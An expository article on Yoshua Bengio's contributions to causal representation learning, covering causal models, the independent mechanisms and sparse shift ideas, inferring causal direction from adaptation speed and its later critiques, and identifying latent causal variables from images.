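# Yoshua Bengio's work on causal representation learning

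## Causal models and the case for learning them

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to identify, from raw data such as the pixels of an image, the variables that cause one another and the rules that link them. It draws on representation learning, in which a neural network learns its own description of its input, and on causal inference, the study of how changing one thing affects another. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, came to the subject from representation learning in the late 2010s. He led work on telling cause from effect by how fast a model adapts, co-wrote an overview of the field in 2021, and later included causal models in Scientist AI, his proposal for an AI that explains and predicts without goals of its own.

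Bengio looked to causality for a model that keeps working when the data change. Researchers usually train and test a system on samples from the same distribution, and a good score there is little evidence that the system will work on any other. Bernhard Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, gives the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a cow because the cow is standing on a beach. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a *distribution shift*. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, wanted what a model had learned in one setting to hold in related ones, and wanted a few new examples to be enough where it did not. They concede that no method can do this for an arbitrary new distribution, so they assumed that changes typically come from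 somebody acting on the world, and that an actor can seldom change many things at once.

### Seeing and setting

A *causal variable* is a quantity in the world that something can change and whose change affects others, such as whether it is raining. A *mechanism* is the rule that gives one variable's value, or its probabilities, from its direct causes. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with one mechanism and one source of randomness for each, drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In symbols, each variable $X_i$ gets its value from an assignment

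$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the variable's parents in the graph (its direct causes), $U_i$ for its own source of randomness, and $f_i$ for the function that combines them. The sources of randomness have to be independent of one another. If two of them were not, some further variable would be causing both, and the model would be missing it.

An *intervention* is a change to a variable or its mechanism from outside. It replaces one of the assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. An intervention that sets $X$ to the value $x$ is written $do(X = x)$. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses interventions to define causation. $X$ has a causal effect on $Y$ if setting $X$ to some value $x$ leads to a different distribution of $Y$ than setting it to some other value $x'$.

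A variable can help predict an outcome even if setting it to a different value would not change that outcome. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates across European countries. A statistician could well train a good predictor of births that uses the number of storks, but a politician could not use it to find out whether more storks would mean more babies. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. All three causal graphs can produce exactly the same joint distribution of storks and births, so no amount of such data can distinguish them without further assumptions. *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), the overview that Bengio co-wrote, repeats the stork example and adds that open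 umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it.

Two variables can have the same correlation with an outcome but affect it differently when we intervene on them. In a toy example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, the activity of two genes has the same strong positive correlation with a trait. Knocking out the first gene reduces the trait because that gene causes it. Knocking out the second does not affect the trait, because that gene and the trait only share a common cause.

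### Rain and umbrellas in numbers

Let $A$ be rain and $B$ an open umbrella, with an arrow from $A$ to $B$. Say it rains 30% of the time, 90% of people have an umbrella open when it rains, and 10% do when it is dry (for the sun, perhaps). Then

$$P(B) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

and, by Bayes' rule, the probability of rain given an open umbrella is $0.27 / 0.34$, or about 0.79.

Handing everyone an open umbrella is the intervention $do(B = \text{open})$. A predictor fitted to past pairs of weather and umbrellas would still give a 0.79 chance of rain. The true chance remains 0.3, because the intervention replaces the umbrella mechanism, and changing an effect does not change its cause. Intervening on the rain, however, gives the same probability as observing it. If someone could make it rain, 90% of umbrellas would open, just as on any wet day.

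Suppose instead that a rainier season raises $P(A)$ from 0.3 to 0.6, while people's habits stay the same. We can write the joint distribution of $A$ and $B$ from cause to effect, as $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$, or from effect to cause, as $P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$, and either form takes three numbers to specify.

| Way of writing it | Number | Before | Rainier season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | $P(A)$ | 0.30 | **0.60** |
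| | $P(B \mid A)$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effect to cause | $P(B)$ | 0.34 | **0.58** |
| | $P(A \mid B)$ | 0.79 | **0.93** |
| | $P(A \mid \text{not } B)$ | 0.05 | **0.14** |

Before the shift, the two versions describe the same distribution and make the same predictions. The shift changes only one thing in the world, but afterward the first version needs one new number and the second needs three.

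### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

The unchanged 0.9 and 0.1 are an example of the *independent causal mechanisms principle*. In Schölkopf's wording, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". The principle applies only to mechanisms, so the variables themselves can still depend strongly on one another, as rain and umbrellas do.

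Causal mechanisms do not influence one another, so changing how often it rains does not change whether people carry umbrellas when it rains. Schölkopf gives a more realistic example, using altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so their joint distributions may look quite different. The effect of altitude on temperature is physical and should be much the same in both countries, but the rule for predicting altitude from temperature does not have this stability.

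The "inform" half says that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. The 0.3 probability of rain, for example, gives no information about what people do with umbrellas. If the model is written backwards, its parts do carry information about each other. With umbrella habits fixed, $P(B)$ equals $0.1 + 0.8 \times P(A)$, so learning that $P(B)$ has moved to 0.58 is enough to work out that $P(A)$ is 0.6, and then to calculate the new $P(A \mid B)$. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues drew a testable prediction from this about semi-supervised learning, in which a learner gets extra inputs without their labels. If the input is the cause and the label its effect, the extra inputs should be useless, because the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism. If the input is the effect, they may help. Handwriting recognition is an example of this second case,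 because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image that the program reads. The group found support for the prediction in results that three other studies had already reported. This is modest evidence, since they ran no new experiments.

The *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis holds that most distribution shifts change only one or a few causal mechanisms. It is consistent with the independence principle but does not follow from it. Under that principle, a change in one mechanism need not change another, but many could still change at once, and a war or a new law might alter dozens. The hypothesis is therefore an empirical conjecture. Bengio and colleagues' reason for it is that agents can usually act on only one or a few variables at a time. This applies better to shifts caused by deliberate action than to other shifts.

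The way people collect data can also cause a shift that favors the effect-to-cause model. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, citing earlier work by Amos Storkey, note that selecting a sample by something downstream of the effect changes both the distribution of the cause and the apparent mechanism. In the umbrella example, if a photographer picks street scenes so that half the people in them hold open umbrellas, $P(B)$ rises to 0.50 while $P(A \mid B)$ and $P(A \mid \text{not } B)$ stay the same. The effect-to-cause model then needs one new number, while the cause-to-effect model needs three (0.42, 0.95 and 0.18). A defender of the hypothesis can correctly answer that the photographer's choice is also a mechanism, and that a graph with a variable for "photographed" would again show a single change, but this helps only a model that contains that variable.

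### Why a causal model should need fewer examples

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues use these two ideas to argue for learning causal models. Suppose each module of a model matches one real mechanism. When the environment changes, most modules remain correct, and only the few that no longer fit need further training. The model should therefore need fewer new examples than one whose parts don't match real mechanisms. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) still gives this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling, and contrasts a causal factorisation with a non-causal one, where the whole model needs fine-tuning.

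The causal version needs fewer observations to adapt because it has to re-estimate only $P(A)$, and every observation bears on that number. The other version has to split its observations by whether the person has an open umbrella. Of fifty people observed in the rainier season, about 29 will have an open umbrella and 21 will not. Only about three of those 21 will be standing in the rain, and the new estimate of $P(A \mid \text{not } B)$ rests on those three.

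The argument holds only if the arrows point the right way, the old mechanisms were learned well, and the shift is sparse. It also requires knowing the variables. The example supplied rain and umbrellas as variables, but a camera delivers pixels, and finding the variables in them is the "representation" part of the subject. The overview offers only an expectation about sample size, and the measurements come from other work. In 2019, Bengio's group reasoned in the opposite direction, using speed of adaptation as a clue to which way an arrow points.

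The overview's case also rests on an assessment of machine learning in 2021. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues wrote that most of the field's successes came from large-scale pattern recognition on suitably collected data from a single distribution, and that researchers treated shifts and interventions as a nuisance to engineer away. They considered the objection that a huge model trained on enough different interventions might generalise across them, and granted that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often do well on benchmarks for distribution shift. But they argued that nobody can check in advance whether the training data are diverse enough, so the error on an unseen shift may still be arbitrarily large. They also argued that a learner using true assumptions about the world should do better than one that ignores them, though this advantage depends on how accurate the assumptions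 are.

### Four levels of model

Causal models fall between a statistical description of a dataset and a description of the physics behind it. The 2021 overview shows this in a table of four kinds of model. Schölkopf had already published the table in 2019, adapting it from a textbook he wrote with Jonas Peters and Dominik Janzing. In the table, a question mark means that the answer is open or depends on the case.

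| Model | Predicts on data like the training data | Predicts under shift or intervention | Answers counterfactuals | Gives physical insight | Can be learned from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Causal graphical | yes | yes | no | ? | ? |
| Structural causal | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| Physical | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |

A physical model is typically a set of differential equations describing how a system's state changes over time. It can be used to answer every question in the table, but it usually takes an intelligent human to come up with one. A computer can often learn a statistical model from data alone, but the model holds only while conditions stay the same. Causal learning aims for something in between, using weak assumptions in place of human expertise.

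Of the two middle rows, a causal graphical model has the arrows and the probabilities, while a structural causal model also has the functions and the sources of randomness, which counterfactual questions depend on. Suppose a woman has her umbrella open on a dry day, and we ask whether it would have been open in the rain. Let $U$ be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything particular to her. In one model she opens her umbrella in rain if $U$ is below 0.9, and in dry weather if $U$ is below 0.1. In a second model the rule for rain is the same, but in dry weather she opens it if $U$ is 0.9 or more. Both models give the earlier probabilities of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in dry weather, and they agree about every intervention. But under the first model her umbrella would certainly have been open in the rain, and under the second it would certainly have been closed.

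### Who contributed what

*Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021) has seven authors, with Bengio listed last. The record at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Schölkopf works, lists him and Francesco Locatello as equal contributors. The paper expands a 2019 text that Schölkopf wrote alone, which already contains the stork example, the four levels, the independence principle and the hypothesis that changes are sparse. The 2021 paper is therefore not evidence that Bengio originated any of these.

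The independence principle comes from Schölkopf's line of work. The 2012 paper states it for a single cause and effect, and adds that if the mechanism changes, there is no reason to expect the cause's distribution to change at the same time. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017), from his group, extends the principle to modules in a learned model. Schölkopf traces the idea of autonomous mechanisms to economists of the 1940s, and describes his own contribution as connecting it to the idea that mechanisms carry no information about each other.

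Bengio started from a different problem, which was how a network should represent its input. In the review *Representation Learning* (2012; journal version 2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent set the goal of *disentangling* the factors behind the data, such as the light, shape and material that produce an image. They observed that these factors tend to change independently, and that only a few change from one input to the next. The later sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is similar, but it concerns changes in the rules governing variables rather than changes in their values between successive inputs. The review left open which training objective would achieve disentanglement.

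Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, added a restriction on how high-level concepts relate. He borrowed it from theories in neuroscience on which a conscious thought holds only a few items at once. A sentence also links only a few concepts, and can still be very likely true. Nobody can predict every pixel of a collapsing pile of blocks, but whether the pile will fall off the table is often easy to call. He proposed that a network should learn concepts that permit predictions of this kind, each involving a few variables. His revision of December 2019 gives the assumption a mathematical form, the sparse factor graph:

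$$P(S) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_j f_j(S_j)$$

Here $S$ is the full set of variables, each factor $f_j$ relates a small subset $S_j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factors represent constraints among variables without specifying which causes which, so the consciousness prior is not yet a causal model. It does agree with the causal view on one point, which is that "disentangled" should not mean statistically independent. As Bengio says there, "fork" and "knife" are separate concepts, but they often appear together.

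## Inferring causal direction from the speed of adaptation

The consciousness prior left out the arrows from causes to effects. In 2019 Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to learn an arrow's direction from data, in a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. They started from the efficiency argument for causal models, that a model with the right arrows needs fewer new examples after a change. If that is true, *adaptation speed* (how few new examples a trained model needs to fit a changed distribution) should show which of two models has the right arrows.

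### Two models that start out equal

Let $A$ and $B$ be variables that can each take $N$ values, and suppose that $A$ causes $B$. One model learns $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$, and another learns $P(B)$ and $P(A \mid B)$. Both train on the same large dataset of $n$ examples. Let $n_i$ be the number of examples with $A = i$, and $n_{ij}$ the number with both $A = i$ and $B = j$. The first model's best estimates are $n_i/n$ for $P(A = i)$ and $n_{ij}/n_i$ for $P(B = j \mid A = i)$, which multiply to $n_{ij}/n$. The second model's estimates also multiply to $n_{ij}/n$, so at this stage the two models have learned the same joint distribution.

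Then the distribution changes. In the experiments the change was a new, randomly drawn $P(A)$, with $P(B \mid A)$ left alone, and the learner got no information about what had changed. It received only a few pairs from the new distribution (20 in the basic set-up), and both models went on training on them. One such round is an *episode*. A model's score for the episode is the probability it gave to the new examples along the way:

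$$L_{A \to B} = P_{\theta_1}(a_1, b_1) \times P_{\theta_2}(a_2, b_2) \times \cdots \times P_{\theta_T}(a_T, b_T)$$

Here $(a_t, b_t)$ is the $t$-th new example or small batch, $T$ is the number of them, and $\theta_t$ denotes the model's parameters when that example or batch arrives. $L_{B \to A}$ is the same product for the other model. A model that adapts slowly assigns low probabilities to the new data for longer, so its product is smaller.

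The method relies on many short episodes because long ones don't help much. With enough data, both models fit the new distribution and agree again. Each episode still needs more than one example, because the models agree when the first one arrives, so it cannot separate them.

### From scores to a belief

A single number holds the learner's belief that $A$ causes $B$. It is $\sigma(\gamma) = 1/(1 + e^{-\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ can be any real number and $\gamma = 0$ means an even bet. After each episode the learner adjusts $\gamma$ to reduce the loss

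$$R = -\log\left[\sigma(\gamma)\,L_{A \to B} + (1 - \sigma(\gamma))\,L_{B \to A}\right]$$

The bracket is the probability of the whole episode's data if $A \to B$ is the right model with probability $\sigma(\gamma)$, and $B \to A$ otherwise. Write $\Delta = \log L_{A \to B} - \log L_{B \to A}$ for the lead of the first model over the second. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \gamma} = \sigma(\gamma) - \frac{\sigma(\gamma)\,L_{A \to B}}{\sigma(\gamma)\,L_{A \to B} + (1 - \sigma(\gamma))\,L_{B \to A}} = \sigma(\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma + \Delta)$$

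By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the middle is the *Bayesian posterior* for $A \to B$, the probability of that hypothesis after combining its prior plausibility, here $\sigma(\gamma)$, with the data. Each step moves the belief towards this posterior. (An appendix to the paper gives the gradient with its sign reversed, which is a slip.)

Suppose the learner starts with $\gamma = 0$, which gives the two directions equal probability, and that $\Delta = 2$ after the first episode, which means the $A \to B$ model gave the data about 7.4 times the probability that the $B \to A$ model did. The gradient is $\sigma(0) - \sigma(2) = 0.50 - 0.88 = -0.38$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so with a learning rate of 1, $\gamma$ rises to 0.38 and the probability assigned to $A \to B$ rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

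Bengio and colleagues also state a proposition that the belief converges to certainty in whichever model has the higher average log-likelihood, but this is too strong. If $\Delta$ is $+2$ in half of the episodes and $-1$ in the other half, $A \to B$ has the higher average, but the belief settles near 0.71, where the effects of the two kinds of episode cancel out. The proof in the 2019 text assumes that one model's likelihood can never exceed the mixture's, but the mixture's likelihood always lies between those of the two models. The belief does converge to certainty if the episodes agree well enough. Even then, the proposition shows only that the belief settles on the model that adapts faster, and showing that this model is the causal one takes a separate argument.

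### Nine numbers against ninety-nine

That separate argument was a count of parameters. With $N = 10$, the distribution $P(A)$ has nine free numbers, because the ten probabilities must sum to one. A conditional table such as $P(B \mid A)$ has ten rows of nine, or 90. If only $P(A)$ changes, the correct model has nine numbers to relearn. Its other 90 are already at their best values, and the expected gradient on them is zero. In the wrong model, a new $P(A)$ alters both $P(B)$ and $P(A \mid B)$, so all 99 numbers need relearning. The group then reasoned that the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to fit. They noted that the advantage would be smaller if $P(B \mid A)$ changed instead. By the same count, the correct model would then have 90 numbers to relearn and the wrong model 99.

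The experimental results matched what the count suggested. With $N = 10$, the group drew 100 training distributions and 100 changed distributions for each, for a total of 10,000 runs. The correct model typically adapted faster, with its largest lead in the first 10 to 20 examples, after which the two curves came together. In a second experiment, the belief in the true direction started at 0.5 and converged to 1 within 500 episodes, for both $N = 10$ and $N = 100$. Results were similar when small neural networks replaced the probability tables and when the variables were continuous, including a case where $B$ followed a randomly generated curve in $A$.

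However, the group changed only the cause in all of these cause-and-effect experiments. They state this in an appendix and leave open what happens when an intervention changes the effect, $B$.

### Changing the effect instead

Bengio himself co-wrote the paper that answered this. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, first object that counting parameters proves nothing about speed. The models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the parameters after each example, and guarantees for that method typically do not depend on how many parameters need updating. They depend on how far the parameters have to travel:

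$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_{\bar\theta})\right] \le \frac{\|\theta^{(0)} - \theta^*\|^2 / c \;+\; c\,G^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

The left side is the expected error after $T$ examples, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution $p^*$ and the model with its parameters averaged over training. On the right, $\theta^{(0)}$ denotes the parameters before the change and $\theta^*$ the nearest ones that fit afterwards, while $c$ sets the learning rate and $G$ bounds the size of the gradients. $G$ is the same for both models, so they differ in the squared distance $\delta = \|\theta^{(0)} - \theta^*\|^2$. Because this is only an upper bound, the actual error could be lower. The group therefore ran simulations, in which models that started further from their target tended to have more error left after 100 steps.

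When the cause changes, the distance favours the correct model by a provable margin. For variables with $K$ values ($K$ is this paper's symbol for $N$),

$$\delta_{\text{wrong}} \ge K\,\delta_{\text{correct}}$$

The proof relies on the parameters being scores on a logarithmic scale, where Bayes' rule is a sum: $\log P(a \mid b) = \log P(a) + \log P(b \mid a) - \log P(b)$. With $P(B \mid A)$ fixed, a shift in the scores for $P(A)$ reappears unchanged in each of the $K$ rows of $P(A \mid B)$. In the rain example, the wetter season multiplies the odds of rain by 3.5 whether or not one has seen an umbrella. The wrong model therefore has to make the same shift $K$ times and also adjust $P(B)$. For $K = 10$, this gives a factor of at least 10, close to the 11 from parameter counting.

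Now let the intervention fall on the effect, so that $B$ takes its values from a new distribution whatever $A$ is. The correct model has to write the new distribution into all $K$ rows of $P(B \mid A)$. The wrong model has to learn it once, in $P(B)$, and then bring every row of $P(A \mid B)$ back to plain $P(A)$. Either job can be the longer one. The difference in distance is

$$\delta_{\text{correct}} - \delta_{\text{wrong}} = (K - 1)\left(\|s^* - c\|^2 - R^2\right)$$

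where $s^*$ is the vector of scores for the new distribution of $B$, and the point $c$ and radius $R$ (not the learning-rate constant and loss above) depend on the distribution before the change. If $s^*$ falls inside the ball of radius $R$ around $c$, the correct model is closer to its target. If it falls outside, the wrong one is. The paper describes this as "falsifying the initial hypothesis".

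How often the new distribution falls outside depends on the kind of starting distribution. The group ran simulations with $K = 20$, drawing 100 starting distributions from each of two priors. The *dense prior*, which the 2019 experiments had used, draws $P(A)$ and each row of $P(B \mid A)$ uniformly from all possible probability vectors. The *sparse prior* draws rows of $P(B \mid A)$ that put most of their probability on a few values.

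| What changed | Dense prior | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | correct model much faster | correct model slightly faster |
| The effect | wrong model faster | no consistent difference |
| Average of five changes to each | correct model faster | no consistent difference |
| One row of $P(B \mid A)$ | neither direction ahead | correct model slightly faster |

Under the dense prior, the model that puts the changed variable first adapted faster in both of the first two cases. The correct model was still faster on average because its lead when the cause changed was larger than its deficit when the effect changed. This average is the fairest test of the 2019 proposal, whose loss sums up adaptation over a set of episodes. Under the sparse prior, changes to the effect produced errors about ten times as large as changes to the cause did, which drowned out any signal from changes to the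 cause.

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence against parameter counting. If only one row of $P(B \mid A)$ changes, the correct model must relearn about $K$ parameters and the wrong one about $K^2$, so parameter counting predicts as large an advantage for the correct model as when the cause changes. But the distances are similar, and the group saw no significant advantage for the correct model.

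The dense prior also weakens the 2019 results somewhat, because it leaves a clue to the causal direction in the starting distribution. The distribution of the effect averages over many random rows, so it tends to be more even than that of the cause. Le Priol and colleagues, repeating an earlier calculation by Chalupka and co-workers, found that the best possible guess of the direction from the starting distribution alone is wrong about 40% of the time for $K = 2$, but only about once in a thousand for $K = 10$. The main 2019 experiment used this prior with ten values. The two models fit the training data equally well, as the group had said, but someone who knew how the data were generated could nearly always have told the direction without any intervention. The sparse prior removes this clue, along with most of the correct model's lead.

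For normally distributed variables with a linear relationship, the same paper found that the correct model adapted slightly faster after a change to the cause, and that the two models tied after a change to the effect. So the 2019 method seems safe only where there is reason to think that changes mostly affect causes. But the method was meant for learners who cannot tell what changed. Someone who knows that a change affected $A$ can do without the method and check whether the distribution of $B$ also changed.

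### Later tests on a few variables

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), working outside Bengio's group, found the same reversal with three variables. Their paper, *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models*, added a variable that influences both cause and effect, such as a person's gender. Changing this third variable did not affect which model adapted faster. Changing the cause favoured the correct model, again by a factor of at least $K$ in squared distance, and changing the effect usually favoured the wrong one. The pattern held for synthetic distributions and for starting distributions estimated from two public datasets, one of coloured handwritten digits and one of personal records. In each case the models worked on frequency tables, not images.

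Other work suggests that, where the method does succeed, the relearning may be unnecessary. Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, trained both models as before but then only measured how much worse each one's conditional distribution predicted the new data. If $P(B \mid A)$ has not changed, its loss should barely rise, while the loss for $P(A \mid B)$ should rise sharply. In the 2019 set-up with $N = 10$, this reached 100% accuracy over 100 runs after 3 iterations, while comparing adaptation speed took 33. The adaptation method did worse than chance for the first few steps, possibly because the wrong model has more parameters changing and so improves faster at first. The shortcut also assumes that $P(B \mid A)$ stays fixed, so it does not help when the effect changes.

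Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, also dropped the intervention and compared how quickly networks learn to predict each variable from the other in ordinary training. The faster direction was the causal one in 26 of 30 synthetic tests, but in only 6 of 30 when the two variables were not on the same scale. The method also fails on linear relationships with normally distributed noise. It measures a different quantity from the one in the 2019 paper, and thirty synthetic tests by one independent researcher are weak evidence for it.

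Where a shift falls also matters for the related problem of predicting well after it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies linear causal models in which a shift adds something to some of the variables. A learner that knows both the graph and which variables shifted can be guaranteed a small error on the new distribution. If it lacks either one, the guarantee can be much weaker, even when the shift is large.

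### Larger graphs

The number of possible graphs grows very quickly with more variables, and the 2019 paper only sketched a way to handle this, by keeping a separate probability for every possible arrow. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019, with Bengio as last author) developed this idea into a method that recovered most synthetic graphs of up to 13 variables. To infer which variable somebody changed, the method selects the one that the old model now predicts worst. It then scores each candidate graph on the remaining variables. The inferred variable was correct 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight. The scoring uses mechanisms trained before the change, so this method doesn't use adaptation speed either.

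*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), which Bengio also co-authored, examined whether causal models adapt faster in larger graphs. The models were given 10 or 20 ready-made variables from synthetic graphs. After an intervention had set one variable to a random value, each model had to predict every variable from the others. All six models had the same architecture, a small neural network for each variable, but differed in which inputs those networks could use and how they were trained. Two "monolithic" models used all the other variables as inputs. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with MAML, a procedure that prepares a network to adapt quickly. The other four models were "structured". One used only a variable's true causes, one only its true effects, one both, and one had to learn the causes from data.

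Without adaptation, the causal models clearly beat the monolithic ones with a few hundred training examples or fewer. The gap shrank as the data grew, and by about 1,000 examples the average scores were similar. The gap was wider for 20 variables than for 10, and wider for sparse graphs than for dense ones. The effect of sparsity makes sense because a model built on the causes can ignore nearly all the other variables in a sparse graph, while a monolithic model has to learn from the data which ones to ignore. The model that learned its own graph did worse than the one with the true graph when data were scarce, because it could not yet identify the arrows.

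The model that used both causes and effects had a better average score than the causal models, because an effect is good evidence about its cause as long as nobody intervenes on the effect. When one of those effects was intervened on, that model and the monolithic models could fail badly at predicting the changed variable's causes, while the causal models remained steady. A user who cares about the worst case would therefore pick a causal model, though this might not be the best choice for average performance.

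After training the models on 1,000 examples, the group also let them adapt. The structured models needed considerably fewer new examples than the monolithic ones, which overfitted when they had only a few. In the causal models, most of the updating was in the network for the changed variable, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts. But the causal models adapted only slightly faster than the other structured models. Most of the gain in speed seems to come from restricting each network to a few relevant inputs. The direction of the arrows seems to add little, so adaptation speed is a weak signal for finding that direction.

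## Recovering causal variables from raw data

The methods in the last section all began with variables that somebody had already chosen and measured. Images don't come with such variables, and pixels make poor causal variables. In an example from the 2021 overview by Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, a finger moves and makes a cube fall. Only the positions of the finger and the cube change, but this alters many pixels, and a change of lighting or camera angle can alter every pixel. A shift that is sparse in the causal variables is usually dense in the pixels, so a learner has to find the variables before it can use sparsity.

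The overview treats an image $X$ as the output of an unknown function of the causal variables, $X = G(S_1, \dots, S_n)$. The $S_i$ are *latent variables*, meaning that nobody observes them and a learner has to infer them from what it does observe. The overview proposes a network in three parts. An *encoder* $q$, a learned function that turns raw observations into a smaller set of variables, maps the image to the sources of randomness $U_1, \dots, U_n$. A causal model $f$ then computes each $S_i$ from its parents and its own $U_i$, and a decoder $p$ turns the result back into an image. Training pushes the whole chain to return what went in:

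$$p(f(q(x))) \approx x$$

Someone who knows the causal graph can build its structure into $f$. The graph is usually unknown, so a single network learns $f$ and $p$ together, and the graph is only implicit in that network. Such a network can reconstruct images perfectly even if none of its internal variables corresponds to a causal variable. The overview therefore adds constraints, such as requiring that the $U_i$ be independent and that the mechanisms stay the same across problems or that only a few of them change. It presents this as a research programme and contains no experiments. It also notes that there may be no single right set of variables. An object can be one variable or several (one for each part), depending on the task and on which interventions the learner observes.

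### Undoing a rotation

Bengio and colleagues had already tried a very small version of the problem in their 2019 paper. They took a cause $A$ and an effect $B$, mixed them by a rotation through an angle $\theta_D$, and gave the learner only the two mixed numbers. The encoder was a second rotation, through an angle $\theta_E$ that the learner had to find. Its outputs were

$$U = A\cos\theta - B\sin\theta, \qquad V = A\sin\theta + B\cos\theta, \qquad \theta = \theta_E + \theta_D$$

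The group set $\theta_D$ to $-\pi/4$, or $-45$ degrees. An encoder angle of $+\pi/4$ cancels this, so $U = A$ and $V = B$. An angle of $-\pi/4$ also works, because it gives $U = B$ and $V = -A$, the same two variables with their order swapped and one sign flipped. An encoder that does nothing leaves an equal mix of $A$ and $B$ in both outputs, so neither direction, $U \to V$ or $V \to U$, should adapt faster than the other.

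In each of 1,000 rounds, a $U \to V$ model and a $V \to U$ model trained on the original distribution, then adapted for five steps to a new distribution in which the mean of $A$ had shifted. Minimizing the loss from the last section, which rewards fast adaptation, now adjusted both the encoder angle and the belief about direction. The angle settled at $+\pi/4$, and the belief moved towards $U \to V$, which is the correct direction for that angle.

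Adaptation speed can therefore, in principle, help to find causal variables as well as the direction of causation between them. But the group say they had tried only the simplest possible encoder, "with a single degree of freedom", whereas an ordinary image network has millions. The shifts also changed only the cause, the case that Le Priol and colleagues later found to favour the method.

### Why images alone do not settle the variables

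The rotation experiment needed changes in distribution. Suppose a learner has only a large collection of images, all from one distribution, showing balls that differ in size and brightness. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ stand for these two properties, and let them be independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Now define

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

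These are also independent and normally distributed, with the same variance as before. A decoder that computes the size and brightness from $w_1$ and $w_2$ and then draws the ball will produce the same images with the same frequencies. The learner therefore can't determine from any number of images whether the "real" variables are size and brightness or two blends of them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this holds beyond the normal distribution. Any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density can be re-mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same. The variables therefore lack *identifiability*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine them, even if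 we ignore harmless differences such as their order. The proof covers only independent variables, though the group expected a similar result for dependent ones.

A method might still succeed in practice if its built-in assumptions suit the data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also did not find that better disentangled models needed fewer examples for later tasks. This is some evidence against the efficiency argument, although the methods were designed to find independent factors rather than causal mechanisms.

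### Two kinds of extra information

Bengio co-wrote two papers, both led by Kartik Ahuja, that prove what a learner can recover when it has more than a pile of images. In Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, the extra information is a view of each scene before and after a small change. An agent nudges one ball, say, and the learner sees both images. It knows neither which latent variable changed nor by how much, so it guesses a change $\delta'_k$ for each kind of nudge and looks for an encoder $q$ that satisfies

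$$q(\tilde x_k) = q(x) + \delta'_k$$

where $x$ is the image before the nudge and $\tilde x_k$ the image after it.

If the true changes $\delta_k$ point in enough different directions, the encoder's output must be a linear function of the true latent variables plus a constant, $\hat z = Mz + c$. Substituting this into the condition above gives $M\delta_k = \delta'_k$. Suppose that each true change affects only one latent variable, and that each guessed change $\delta'_k$ likewise has only one non-zero entry. Then each column of $M$ has only one non-zero entry, and because $M$ is invertible, these entries are all in different rows. The encoder therefore recovers every latent variable, up to order, scale and a constant offset.

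The latent variables can depend on one another in any way, provided their distribution is continuous and covers the whole space. But the method requires that the learner know how many there are, that different latent values always give different images, and that every scene (or at least every small neighbourhood of similar scenes) undergo the same set of changes. If an agent always moves a ball horizontally and vertically at the same time, the learner can separate the balls but not each ball's two coordinates. Overlapping changes can make the coordinates separable, if the learner knows which changes act on the same variables.

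The group tested the method on computer-drawn images of two to four balls. They scored it by the average correlation between each true variable and the learned one matched to it, where 1 is a perfect result. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.994 when one coordinate moved at a time, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when two moved together. With a wider variety of pairs, the scores for two coordinates rose to between 0.86 and 0.93.

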